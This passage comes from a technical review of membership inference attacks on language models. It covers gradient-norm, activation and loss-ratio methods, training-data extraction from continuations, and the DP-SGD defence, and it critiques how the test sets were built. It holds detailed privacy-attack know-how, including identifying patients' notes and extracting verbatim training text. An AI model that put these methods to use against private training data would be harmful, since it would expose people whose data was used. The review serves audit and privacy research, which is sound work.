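| 15,000 | 0.776 | 0.763 | 19.5% |

They conclude that about 1,000 examples are enough, which is roughly one part in 100,000 of the training data. That is reasonable for the AUC but far too few for the true positive rate, which was nearly four times higher with 10,000 examples. The figures for the smallest samples are also very uncertain. With 100 examples, the 95% margin on the logistic regression's AUC was ±0.067.

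SAFR AI Lab proposes using the attack for audits. A company would disclose its weights and as few as 1,000 training examples, and a court or regulator could then test whether the company had trained on a particular work. At that sample size, the neural network missed more than 90% of members at an FPR of 1%, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the company had not trained on the work. The auditor would also need a random sample of held-out texts that matched the training data in every other respect. The post assumes that this sample is available, but it is the hardest part of the audit to obtain.

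### The grey-box version

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without the weights, using a distorted copy of the last layer's gradient that they reconstructed from the model's logits. Across the seven models, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.664 to 0.694 with a logistic regression and from 0.610 to 0.672 with a neural network.

On the three smallest models, the grey-box attack had about the same AUC as the white-box one. It was much weaker at low false positive rates. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it found 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 12.6% and 24.3% for the two white-box classifiers. The paper's tables contradict the lab's blog post, which describes the grey-box attack as comparable to the white-box ones at low false positive rates.

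This attack is especially likely to pick up differences in wording. The gradient of the last layer adds up the prediction errors for every token in the vocabulary, and the grey-box features preserve much of that information. A logistic regression can learn from them that members contain certain words more often than the model expects. A blind classifier that counts words might perform equally well.

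### The failure at 2.8 billion parameters

Every attack based on norms did badly on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The single threshold had an AUC of 0.480, the logistic regression 0.562 and the neural network 0.537. Model size can't be the reason, since the attacks worked on the next smaller and next larger models. The paper doesn't explain the failure, and neither does the researchers' later work on membership tests.

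On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the grey-box logistic regression had an AUC of 0.664, not far below its usual score, and a true positive rate of 4.2% at an FPR of 1%, its best on any model. The last layer's gradient therefore still separated the two groups of texts, so the problem must have been with the norms.

The strangest result came from the logistic regression that used only the three input-embedding norms. Its AUC on this model was 0.449, with a 95% margin of ±0.018. A classifier with no signal to learn from should score about 0.5 on new texts, and this one scored reliably lower. A few extreme values could have misled the regression, or the researchers could have computed the norms for this model incorrectly, but no documentation supports either explanation.

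The attack's failure on the 2.8-billion-parameter model doesn't favour either explanation of its success on the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models. Whether the attack detects membership or a difference between the training and validation texts, it should also have worked on a model of intermediate size trained on the same data. The failure is therefore a reason to replicate the experiment.

### Picking out the true continuation

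An attacker who wants to extract training data can have a model generate many continuations of a passage, then use a membership attack to pick out the one that came from the training set. Wang and colleagues tested the second step on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They took training texts of 100 tokens, kept the first 50 tokens of each and had the model generate 20 alternative endings. The classifier then had to rank the true text above all 20 alternatives. (The researchers inserted the true ending themselves, because a pretrained model is very unlikely to generate it.)

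The membership classifiers were poor at identifying the true text. The logistic regression ranked it first 15.2% of the time and the neural network 22.1%, compared with 4.8% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the gradient norms of true and generated texts.

| Classifier | AUC | True text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on members and non-members | 0.631 | 15.2% |
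| Neural network, trained on members and non-members | 0.695 | 22.1% |
| Logistic regression, trained on true and generated text | 0.948 | 90.1% |
| Neural network, trained on true and generated text | 0.946 | 88.3% |

The researchers explain that telling training texts from validation texts is a different task from telling training texts from generated ones. This is surely right, but it means the 90% figure doesn't measure membership inference. The new classifiers could succeed by recognising machine-generated text, which is more predictable than human writing because the model's sampling settings favoured likely tokens. To show that membership mattered, the researchers would have to try the same classifiers on held-out texts. If the classifiers picked out the true ending just as often for texts the model had never seen, the result would have nothing to do with training data.

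In this experiment, the same kinds of gradient-norm features produced a mediocre classifier for one distinction and an excellent one for another, depending only on the labels. It is therefore important to know exactly how the members and non-members differed in the main test.

### Whether the training and validation texts matched

*Pandora's White-Box* used models trained on deduplicated text and took its non-members from the Pile's validation set. In later work, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers note that Pythia's developers deduplicated only the training data, so its distribution differs from that of the validation set.

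Deduplication removes extra copies of documents from the Pile's training split but not from its validation split, so the validation set will contain more repeated material than the training set. When one copy of a document falls in each split, the validation copy counts as a non-member even though the model has trained on an identical text.

This could explain the thresholding result, in which nearly all the texts with the smallest norms were non-members, though nobody has checked. It wouldn't by itself explain why members had smaller norms in general, because extra familiar text in the validation set should lower the AUC. A supervised attack could exploit the mismatch in either direction.

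The paper doesn't describe how the researchers packed the validation texts. Pythia's developers joined documents together to fill each 2,048-token training sequence. If the validation texts were single documents, many would be shorter, and a classifier could detect their length from the gradient norms. The code that Wang and colleagues released in 2024 has a "pack" option, which appears in the example command for the loss attack. This suggests that they knew about the issue and packed the validation texts too, but it doesn't establish what they did for the gradient experiments.

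Researchers still disagree about whether the Pile's own splits are a fair test. Hallinan and colleagues describe Pythia's training and test data as independent samples from the same distribution, which is a fair description of the original Pile but not of the deduplicated training set. Jiang et al. (2025), in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, built deduplicated test sets for Pythia and other models and used statistical tests to look for distribution shifts that earlier informal checks would miss.

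*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by taking both groups from the training data. Pythia's developers shuffled the packed sequences before training and published the order. *CheckMIABench* therefore uses the model at step 97,000, with sequences from before that step as members and sequences from the next 1,500 steps, which the model hadn't yet seen, as non-members. Both groups went through the same deduplication and packing. Four kinds of blind classifier, each trained on 4,000 texts per group, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split.

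The six published attacks did no better, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Pandora's White-Box* had also tested three of them on the same 1-billion-parameter model, at nearly the same point in training.

| Attack on the 1-billion-parameter model | AUC, training against validation texts | AUC, before against after the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
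| Loss | 0.534 | 0.513 |
| Min-K | 0.539 | 0.502 |
| MoPe | 0.557 | 0.495 |

The drop for the loss attack could be due to chance. The drop for MoPe is about four standard errors, so the original test set probably inflated its score. MoPe's AUC fell even more on the smaller models, from 0.64 in the team's original tests to 0.495 on the new split for the model with 160 million parameters, and from 0.65 to 0.504 for the one with 410 million. *Firm Foundations for Membership Inference Attacks Against Large Language Models*, an earlier version of this work that Wang, Wang and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2025, warns that subtle shifts between the groups "can completely change performance".

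*CheckMIABench* doesn't include the gradient-norm attacks or cite *Pandora's White-Box*. Its new split could have settled the matter, because 1,000 test texts in each group are more than enough to confirm or refute an AUC of 0.79, though too few to detect one of 0.51.

A comparison with a loss-based attack gives another reason to doubt that the original score was mostly due to membership. The attack by Hayes and colleagues, which needs far more compute, reached an AUC of only 0.553 against a model of about the same size, even though that model had seen about a tenth as many tokens per parameter, which should make any single text easier to detect. Gradients might reveal more than losses, but if membership explained a gap this wide, layer-wise norms from a single model would have to contain far more information about membership than the best loss-based attack can extract.

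For now, the safest reading of the 0.786 is that gradient norms can distinguish the Pile's deduplicated training text from its ordinary validation text. Repeating the attack on a very early Pythia checkpoint, from before the model had trained on most of the member texts, would be a simple way to find out how much of this separation is due to membership.

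## Newer gradient attacks on open language models

In 2026, papers on three attacks, GDS, OR-MIA and G-Drift, reported that gradients can identify a language model's training texts with an AUC or accuracy above 0.9, well beyond the AUC of 0.79 in *Pandora's White-Box*. All three attacks are supervised, and none of the papers compares its attack with a blind classifier trained on the same texts. There are good reasons to think that much of each score comes from differences between the member and non-member texts themselves.

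### The shape of a gradient

Zhang and colleagues' method, GDS ("gradient deviation scores"), computes eight statistics of size, position and concentration for each LoRA gradient matrix. A small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units then classifies the text. For each test set, the researchers trained this network on 30% of the texts and tested it on the other 70%.

They compared GDS with several attacks, including FSD, which fine-tunes the model on fresh non-members and measures how much the loss on each candidate falls. The results for LLaMA-7B were:

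| Test set | Loss: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | FSD: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | GDS: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.69 | 14% | 0.92 | 41% | 0.96 | 84% |
| ArxivTection | 0.70 | 14% | 0.94 | 81% | 0.97 | 85% |
| BookTection | 0.71 | 25% | 0.92 | 55% | 0.98 | 92% |
| BookMIA | 0.56 | 21% | 0.98 | 91% | 0.99 | 99% |

In all four sets, the members are older than the non-members. On WikiMIA, blind classifiers by Meeus and colleagues and by Das and colleagues both scored higher than GDS, although Das and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the texts instead of 30%. On BookMIA, word counting reached an AUC of 0.94.

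The BookMIA results are especially hard to explain by membership. GDS had an AUC of 0.99 on GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT, but the loss attack had AUCs of 0.29, 0.22 and 0.23, which means the supposed members were much harder for these models to predict than the non-members. Training on a text lowers its loss, so something else must separate the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues tested for an effect of dates by deleting every year from the WikiMIA texts. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.84 for GDS, from 0.92 to 0.76 for FSD, and from 0.82 to 0.59 for Min-K++, a variant of Min-K that compares each token's probability with those of the alternatives. The researchers take the smaller drop for GDS as a sign that it doesn't exploit the dates. But an article about an election still names the candidates without the year, and a classifier with 1,792 features could pick up such clues in many ways. Running a blind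 classifier on the edited texts would have shown how much of the difference between members and non-members remained.

A GDS classifier trained on one collection transfers poorly to another, even with the same language model, which suggests that it has not learned what training does to a gradient. GDS had an AUC of 0.66 when trained on ArxivTection and tested on WikiMIA, and 0.68 in the other direction. A loss threshold, which needs no labelled examples, did slightly better on both sets. A classifier trained on a mixture of the two reached 0.95, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evidence of generalizable patterns. This evidence is weak, because a classifier that has seen examples from both collections can learn the peculiarities of each.

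Some of the baselines also need checking. The paper reports four simple attacks on five models, and in all 20 cases the AUCs on WikiMIA and ArxivTection differ by at most 0.01. Such close agreement is unlikely between encyclopedia pages and scientific papers, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. The researchers also used early stopping, which ends training when results on a validation set stop improving. They describe only training and validation sets, so they may have used the test texts to choose the stopping point.

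Removing the two size statistics lowered the AUC by 0.02 on WikiMIA and 0.01 on ArxivTection. Size may still matter, because three of the remaining statistics also depend on the gradient's overall size. The most useful statistic measured how far the largest entries lie from the central column of the matrix. Without it, the true positive rate on WikiMIA fell from 84% to 62%. But a text's subject, as well as its membership, probably influences which columns it affects most.

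The experiment that motivated GDS doesn't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for seven passes over BookMIA texts it hadn't seen, and found that the weight updates became smaller and sparser, mostly in the first two passes. They measured the average update during repeated training on a small collection, which doesn't show how much a single pass through a huge collection changes the gradient on one text.

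### A control hidden in the MIMIR results

GDS did much worse on MIMIR, which takes both members and non-members from the Pile. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of MIMIR's overlap filters they used, but it was almost certainly the strict one, which leaves non-members that are unlike the rest of their source. Their loss attack had an AUC of 0.78 on both PubMed Central and arXiv with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Duan and colleagues got 0.78 and 0.79 on a larger Pythia with the strict filter, and only 0.51 and 0.53 with the standard one.

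The table sets their results beside the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues on the strict split. All figures are AUCs.

| Source | Word counts, no model | Loss, Pythia-6.9B | GDS, Pythia-6.9B | GDS, OPT-6.7B | GDS, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PubMed Central | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
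| GitHub | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

On Pythia, GDS beat word counting by between 0.01 and 0.07. (The loss score for Wikipedia may be wrong, since the loss scores for Wikipedia and Pile-CC are identical on four of the five models.)

GDS separated the PubMed "members" from the "non-members" better on OPT and LLaMA than on Pythia, even though Pythia was trained on the whole Pile, including PubMed Central. Meta trained OPT on selected parts of the Pile that didn't include PubMed Central, and its published list of LLaMA's sources doesn't include it either. GDS also had an AUC of 0.95 on LLaMA for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems that isn't on Meta's list.

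This is close to an ideal control, although Zhang and colleagues don't present it as one, because it shows what the attack does to a model that didn't train on the member texts. Some of the PubMed articles may have reached OPT and LLaMA through ordinary web pages, but there is no obvious reason why the Pile's training articles would have done so more often than its test articles. GDS therefore appears to detect the effect of the filter, at least on PubMed Central.

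### Adding noise to the text

OR-MIA, an attack by Song and colleagues, tests whether members have gradient norms that are smaller and change less when noise is added. The attacker computes the L2 norm of the gradient on the original text and on nine copies with random noise, whose standard deviation rises from 0.1 in the first copy to 0.9 in the last. A support vector machine, a classifier that here can draw a curved boundary, then uses the ten norms to decide whether the text is a member.

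Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so the researchers presumably added it to the input embeddings, though they don't say so. If they did, the noise may have overwhelmed the text. Many language models start training with embedding entries of about 0.02, and unless training had made these much larger, even the first noisy copy would be close to gibberish. The attack still scores the model on predicting the original tokens. The gradient norms for the noisy copies would then depend largely on the number of tokens and how common they are, which vary between texts for reasons unrelated to whether the model was trained on them.

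These are the accuracies on texts from the Pile:

| Model | Loss | MoPe | Norm of the original text | OR-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 51.4% | 71.3% | 67.1% | 95.7% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 53.8% | 73.4% | 68.1% | 95.1% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 56.9% | 73.9% | 69.9% | 95.0% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 58.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% | 96.0% |
| LLaMA, 6 billion | 59.1% | 61.2% | 77.8% | 94.6% |

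Song and colleagues also tested both methods on arXiv papers and posts from the forum Hacker News. Across all three collections, OR-MIA was right 87% to 98% of the time, and the plain norm 64% to 81%.

The MoPe column is a reason to distrust the others. An accuracy of 73.9% would normally come with an AUC of at least 0.739. But in the paper that introduced MoPe, its AUC on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia never exceeded 0.56, and thresholding the norm of the weight gradient didn't work either. The same simple attacks do far better on Song and colleagues' texts, so members and non-members are probably much easier to tell apart in those texts.

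The paper doesn't explain where the non-members came from, so readers can't check this. It also doesn't explain how the researchers knew which texts the LLaMA models were trained on, and Meta hasn't released those training sets. OR-MIA's best result, 97.9%, was on Hacker News posts with the larger LLaMA model, but Meta didn't list Hacker News among its sources for the original LLaMA.

The tests were small. According to the results table, each run used 30 texts per class for calibration and testing, although the set-up description gives 1,000 known texts per class and test sets of 10 to 100. With 60 test texts, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A result that far above 50% is not due to chance, but a test this small can't measure performance at a low false positive rate, because a single false positive among 30 non-members is a rate of 3.3%.

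The paper is also inconsistent about which weights it uses to compute the norm. One part uses all of them, while another uses those in a middle layer, chosen because it gave the best results on known examples.

The theory behind the attack contains two mistakes. According to a theorem in the paper, a point is a local minimum *if and only if* the gradient there is zero. But a zero gradient isn't enough, since the function $-w^2$ has a zero gradient at $w=0$, which is its maximum. The more important mistake is to apply the true half of the theorem, that the gradient is zero at a local minimum, to each training text, when it holds only for the total training loss.

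### Pushing the model away from an answer

G-Drift uses gradient ascent, as the active attack of Nasr and colleagues did, but takes only one step and involves no further training. Ranjan and colleagues designed it for pairs of questions and answers. The attacker:

1. gives the model the question, and records its loss on the first token of the answer, the logit of that token, and the projection of the last layer's features onto a fixed random direction;
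2. moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss, with a learning rate of 0.01;
3. records the same three numbers again, along with the distance that the features moved;
4. restores the original weights and gives the seven numbers to a logistic regression.

The change in loss is closely related to the gradient norm. If the gradient is $g$, the step moves the weights by $\eta g$, and for a small step the loss rises by about

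$$\ell(\theta+\eta g,x)-\ell(\theta,x)\approx \eta\, g\cdot g=\eta\,\|g\|_2^2.$$

The loss on an example with twice the gradient norm should therefore increase about four times as much. Ranjan and colleagues rescaled the increases to run from 0 to 1 and found that, on LLaMA, they averaged 0.302 for members and 0.300 for non-members. Unless the step was too large for the approximation to hold, this is fairly direct evidence that average squared gradient norms hardly differed between the groups.

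The full attack nevertheless had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.9998 on three collections and three models: LLaMA-3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma-3 4B. Each collection had 500 members and 500 non-members, with 20% kept for testing. Before attacking the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on the members to make them memorise the facts, so the results are weak evidence about texts that a model saw once during pretraining.

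The baseline results are puzzling. An attack based on perplexity, which is another form of the loss, had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.62, while Min-K, which uses the same token probabilities, had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90. If the models had strongly memorised the members, their losses on those answers should have been low, and the perplexity attack should have performed better.

The paper also describes the non-members in two different ways. They are questions about later events and questions with wrong answers in the main text, but excerpts from books and question-and-answer pairs with different content in the appendix. Under either description, the members and non-members are not random halves of one collection.

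The gradient step contributed little. On WikiMIA questions with LLaMA, the AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 when the researchers removed the measurements made after the step. Removing the two projections lowered it further, to 0.904. The projection made before the step depends only on the question, because the model hasn't yet received the answer. Any membership information in it must come from a difference between the groups' questions or from how fine-tuning changed the model's representation of the questions it trained on. Running the attack on the same models before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

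Ranjan and colleagues also contradict themselves about the direction of the signal. The abstract says that members' features drift less, but the introduction says that they drift more. On average, the projection moved less for members, by 0.332 compared with 0.505 on the rescaled measure. But in an appendix example, a question about where the Eiffel Tower is produced a shift of 0.99 in a model trained on the question, compared with 0.05 in one that wasn't. Comparing models on the same question is the better design because the question's difficulty can't affect the result, though the paper does this for only one fact.

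### Reading activations instead

An attacker who has the weights can use activations instead of gradients. Activations are the values the model computes while making a prediction, so collecting them needs only a forward pass. Tan, Luan and colleagues, in *Was My Data Used for Training?* (2026), collected the last token's activations in every layer and trained a network to place members close together and non-members far from them. Their method, NART, gives a new text the label of the nearest known example. It splits long texts into pieces of up to 128 tokens, labels each piece, and takes a majority vote.

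Their main test was better designed than those of the three gradient attacks. They collected Wikipedia pages, news stories and arXiv papers published after the models' training cutoffs, split each collection at random, and fine-tuned models on one part for three or four passes. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on these texts. On four of the models, the researchers compared NART with other attacks:

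| Attack | Information it uses | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | 0.48–0.53 |
| Linear probe | Activations of one layer | 0.72–0.84 |
| PARSING | Gradients, activations and losses | 0.73–0.82 |
| NART | Activations of all layers | 0.97–1.00 |

PARSING did no better than a simple probe on activations, even though it also used gradients. This is evidence against one way of using gradients, and a better classifier might have used them more effectively.

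NART's own scores look surprisingly high for models on which the loss reveals nothing about membership. With LLaMA3-8B and the news stories, activations from layers 7, 18 and 25, each used alone, gave AUCs of 0.987, 0.569 and 0.991. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so it would be strange for the signal to disappear and then return. The classifier may be unstable, or it may be relying on some difference other than membership that the blind tests missed.

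Tan and colleagues also attacked the pretrained 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. On the Pile's training and test texts, NART had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 and found about 19% to 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. On MIMIR, it had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97 and found 30% to 36%. If these figures measured membership, they would contradict the usual view that one pass over the training data leaves only a weak trace. But the researchers report blind tests only for their own three collections, and they don't say which MIMIR filter they used.

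NART is also less reliable on kinds of text that its classifier was not trained on. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and arXiv texts had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.89 on news stories, although one trained on news and arXiv texts did very well on Wikipedia. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses another internal signal, the pattern of attention between tokens and how it changes from layer to layer, and reports better results than attacks based on output confidence.

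### Better signals and better tests

Attacks that compare the directions of gradients, as Suri and colleagues did on small models, may be more promising than those that summarise each gradient separately. GradAudit, the attack in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026), applies a similar idea to models that process both images and text. It divides the gradient into parts with different functions, keeps the parts most sensitive to training, and measures their similarity to the same parts of gradients from known training data. It still needs well-matched examples of training and non-training data.

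The 2026 results also fit the view in *Excess Separability* (2026) that most of the reported success of membership inference on language models comes from how researchers built the member and non-member sets. Stricter test sets now exist, but nobody has yet reported results on them for GDS, OR-MIA or G-Drift.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a set of member and non-member texts for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They kept only non-members that shared fewer than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, then chose members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A word-counting classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50. The best unsupervised attack, which divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, averaged 0.68 overall and 0.59 on pretraining texts. The best supervised attack also averaged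 0.68, but supervised attacks did worse when tested on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on.

*OLMo-Detect* leaves out gradient attacks because it assumes that the attacker can't see gradients. It filters out non-members whose phrases are common in the training data and matches word frequencies between members and non-members, but these steps don't ensure that the members' phrases are equally rare elsewhere in that data. An attack could exploit any such difference without detecting membership.

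*CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by comparing training sequences from before and after a checkpoint. Besides Pythia, it covers the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 88% of the way through its first pass through its training data. Wang and colleagues also released a code library for adding new attacks. Running GDS on as many sequences as they used for each blind classifier would probably take less than a day on one graphics processor.

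## Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller collection, such as a hospital's notes or a company's emails. Membership inference works much better on this collection than on the pretraining data. Researchers' fine-tuning sets often hold about 10,000 texts, and the model typically makes three passes over them. Training also ends soon after the model last sees each text, so few later updates weaken that text's effect on the model. In pretraining, a single pass leaves only a faint effect, and many updates can follow it. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can also download the original and use it as a reference model.

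Tests on fine-tuned models are also easier to trust. A researcher can shuffle a collection, fine-tune on one part and hold back the rest, so the membership labels are certain and members don't differ systematically from non-members in date or format. An auditor can also add test texts to the fine-tuning data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes having a language model write unusual texts, called canaries, that resemble the private data. The auditor can inspect and repeat them freely because they contain no one's private information.

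### Gradient norms on hospital notes

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) applied layer-wise gradient norms to fine-tuned language models in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, three years before *Pandora's White-Box*. They continued training BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2 on hospital notes. BERT and DistilBERT learn to fill in hidden words, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token. The main dataset, MIMIC-III, covers 46,000 patients and 695 million tokens. The models trained for up to four passes on notes from 70% of the patients, and the other patients' notes served as non-members.

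The researchers compared three kinds of attack:

- The loss attack used the average training loss as its threshold.
- The attention attack measured how widely each of BERT's 144 attention heads spread its attention over the text, and kept four statistics per head.
- The gradient attack took the squared norm of each layer's gradient, which gave 202 numbers for BERT.

For the last two, they trained a logistic regression on 20% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

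The gradient attack did best, but its highest advantage was only about 7%, against GPT-2, which means it was right about 53.5% of the time. The comparison also favours gradients, because the gradient classifier was trained on labelled texts while the loss attack used one fixed threshold. None of the attacks compared the model with its public base version.

The leakage probably stayed low because the dataset was very large for fine-tuning and because hospital notes contain a lot of copied text, which puts near-identical passages among both members and non-members. Averaging the loss over all of a patient's notes made the loss attack stronger, and patients with rarer combinations of diseases tended to be easier to identify.

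### Comparing losses with the base model

Wang and colleagues found that attacking fine-tuned models required none of the methods they had built for pretrained ones. Their attack divides a text's loss under the fine-tuned model by its loss under the base model, and classifies the text as a member if the ratio is low. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a software licence from 0.50 to 0.48 and the loss on an unusual email from 4.0 to 3.2. The ratios are 0.96 for the licence and 0.80 for the email, so the attack ranks the email as the more likely member, which is correct if only the email was in the fine-tuning set. A threshold on the fine-tuned loss alone would favour the licence.

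They fine-tuned Pythia models for a single pass on texts from the Pile's validation set. (The main text gives the number of texts as 1,000 and the appendix as 500.)

| Parameters | Loss: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Loss ratio: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.613 | 5.0% | 0.986 | 94.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.741 | 5.8% | 0.964 | 94.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.777 | 5.8% | 0.947 | 92.6% |

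Membership was detectable long before the model could reproduce its training data verbatim. With the largest of these models, an attacker used the first 50 tokens of a fine-tuning text to generate 20 continuations, then chose among them by loss ratio. The chosen continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.8% of texts after one pass over the data, 59% after three passes, and 90% after four.

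Near-perfect detection is not typical of fine-tuned models, though. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* compares thirteen earlier attacks on eleven datasets, and the strongest had an average AUC of 0.754. In one of the paper's experiments, fine-tuning Pythia on 10,000 texts for three passes lowered the loss per token by 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. Most of the improvement came from learning the collection's subject and style, which lowers the loss on both groups. Wang and colleagues may have had a better result because their collection was much smaller, but their texts were also fairly long, at about 440 tokens each, and nobody has separated the two effects.

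Using the same losses better can recover some of the difference. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) use only tokens where the model's top guess is wrong, because the last-layer gradient is small where the model is confident and right. Their score is the sum of the increases in log probability at those tokens, relative to the base model, divided by the total size of the decreases. If the changes at four such tokens are +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

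On GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 10,000 Wikipedia extracts, this score identified 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, while comparing the fine-tuned model's total loss with the base model's identified 5.2%. Although the attack's design is based on the gradient, running it requires only token probabilities, not gradients.

The method of fine-tuning mattered even more than the attack. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on news articles, either by changing all the weights or by training only added LoRA matrices:

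| Model | All weights: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

They tried only one LoRA setting, so a larger or more heavily trained set of matrices could leak more.

### What gradient norms add

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of gradient norms and losses on fine-tuned models. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models for three passes over AG News (news headline classification), OAsst (chatbot conversations) or MedQA (medical exam questions). Each dataset had 8,000 to 10,000 examples, and each test used 512 random members and 512 random non-members. They separately thresholded the gradient norms for the LoRA matrices and the input embeddings. The table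 gives AUCs, and "against base" means the attacker subtracts the fine-tuned model's score from the base model's.

| Model and data | Loss | Norm, LoRA matrices | Norm, input embeddings | Loss against base | Min-K%++ against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, AG News | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 XL, OAsst | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 XL, MedQA | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.547 | 0.566 |
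| Pythia-2.8B, AG News | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.630 | 0.661 | 0.721 |
| Pythia-2.8B, OAsst | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.606 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MedQA | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.602 | 0.583 | 0.686 |
| Llama-2 7B, AG News | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.650 | 0.705 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2 7B, OAsst | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.721 |
| Llama-2 7B, MedQA | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.775 |

Neither norm did worse than the plain loss, and the gains in AUC were at most 0.025 for the LoRA matrices and 0.039 for the input embeddings. With 512 texts in each group, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.018, so no single gain is strong evidence, but their consistent direction suggests that the norms contain a little extra information. This agrees with the results for image classifiers, where norms also raised the AUC slightly.

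Comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's identified members better than the LoRA gradient norm in eight of nine cases, but better than the input-embedding gradient norm in only four. Comparing the two models' Min-K%++ scores was better than both norms in eight cases. An attacker who has the base model therefore has little reason to rely on a plain gradient norm.

A fine-tuned model's gradient norms can also be compared with the base model's. Subtracting one model's input-embedding norm from the other's raised the AUC in three cases and lowered it in six, whereas the same subtraction improved the loss attack every time. Ran and colleagues couldn't do this for the LoRA norm because the base model has no LoRA matrices. They could have used the gradient on the original weights, which both models share, or taken a ratio of norms instead of a difference, but they tested neither.

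They also report only AUCs and single thresholds. A classifier trained on layer-wise norms might do better, and fine-tuned models would be a good setting to test one because the member and non-member texts match. The closest existing method is PARSING, which did no better than a simple probe on activations.

Attacks on fine-tuned models have to be compared after a realistic amount of training, because Ran and colleagues found that after ten passes over the training data, the best AUCs approached 1 and the attacks became hard to tell apart.

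### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The main defence with a mathematical guarantee limits the size of each example's gradient during training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the standard version, called DP-SGD. At each step, the computer scales down any per-example gradient $g(x)$ whose L2 norm exceeds a limit $C$, adds the results together, and adds random noise:

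$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{x\in B}\frac{g(x)}{\max\left(1,\ \|g(x)\|_2/C\right)} + \text{noise}\right).$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of examples in the batch. The noise has a separate Gaussian value for every weight, with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

For example, a model with two weights might be trained on a batch of two examples, with $C=1$ and $\sigma=1$. Their gradients are (3, 4), with norm 5, and (0.3, −0.4), with norm 0.5. Clipping shrinks the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.1) and its average over the batch is (0.2, 0.55). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.02, −0.055).

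Leaving out the first example would have changed the original sum by a vector of length 5, but it changes the clipped sum by a vector of length 1, which is no larger than the typical noise on a single weight. Large batches make the noise less harmful to the model because the useful part of the sum grows with the number of examples, while the noise doesn't.

The defence limits how much membership can affect the model's weights. Clipping happens only during training, so an attacker can still compute the full gradient on the finished model, with no limit on its norm.

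The guarantee has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small extra probability $\delta$. Applied to the set of models on which an attacker would answer "member", this gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

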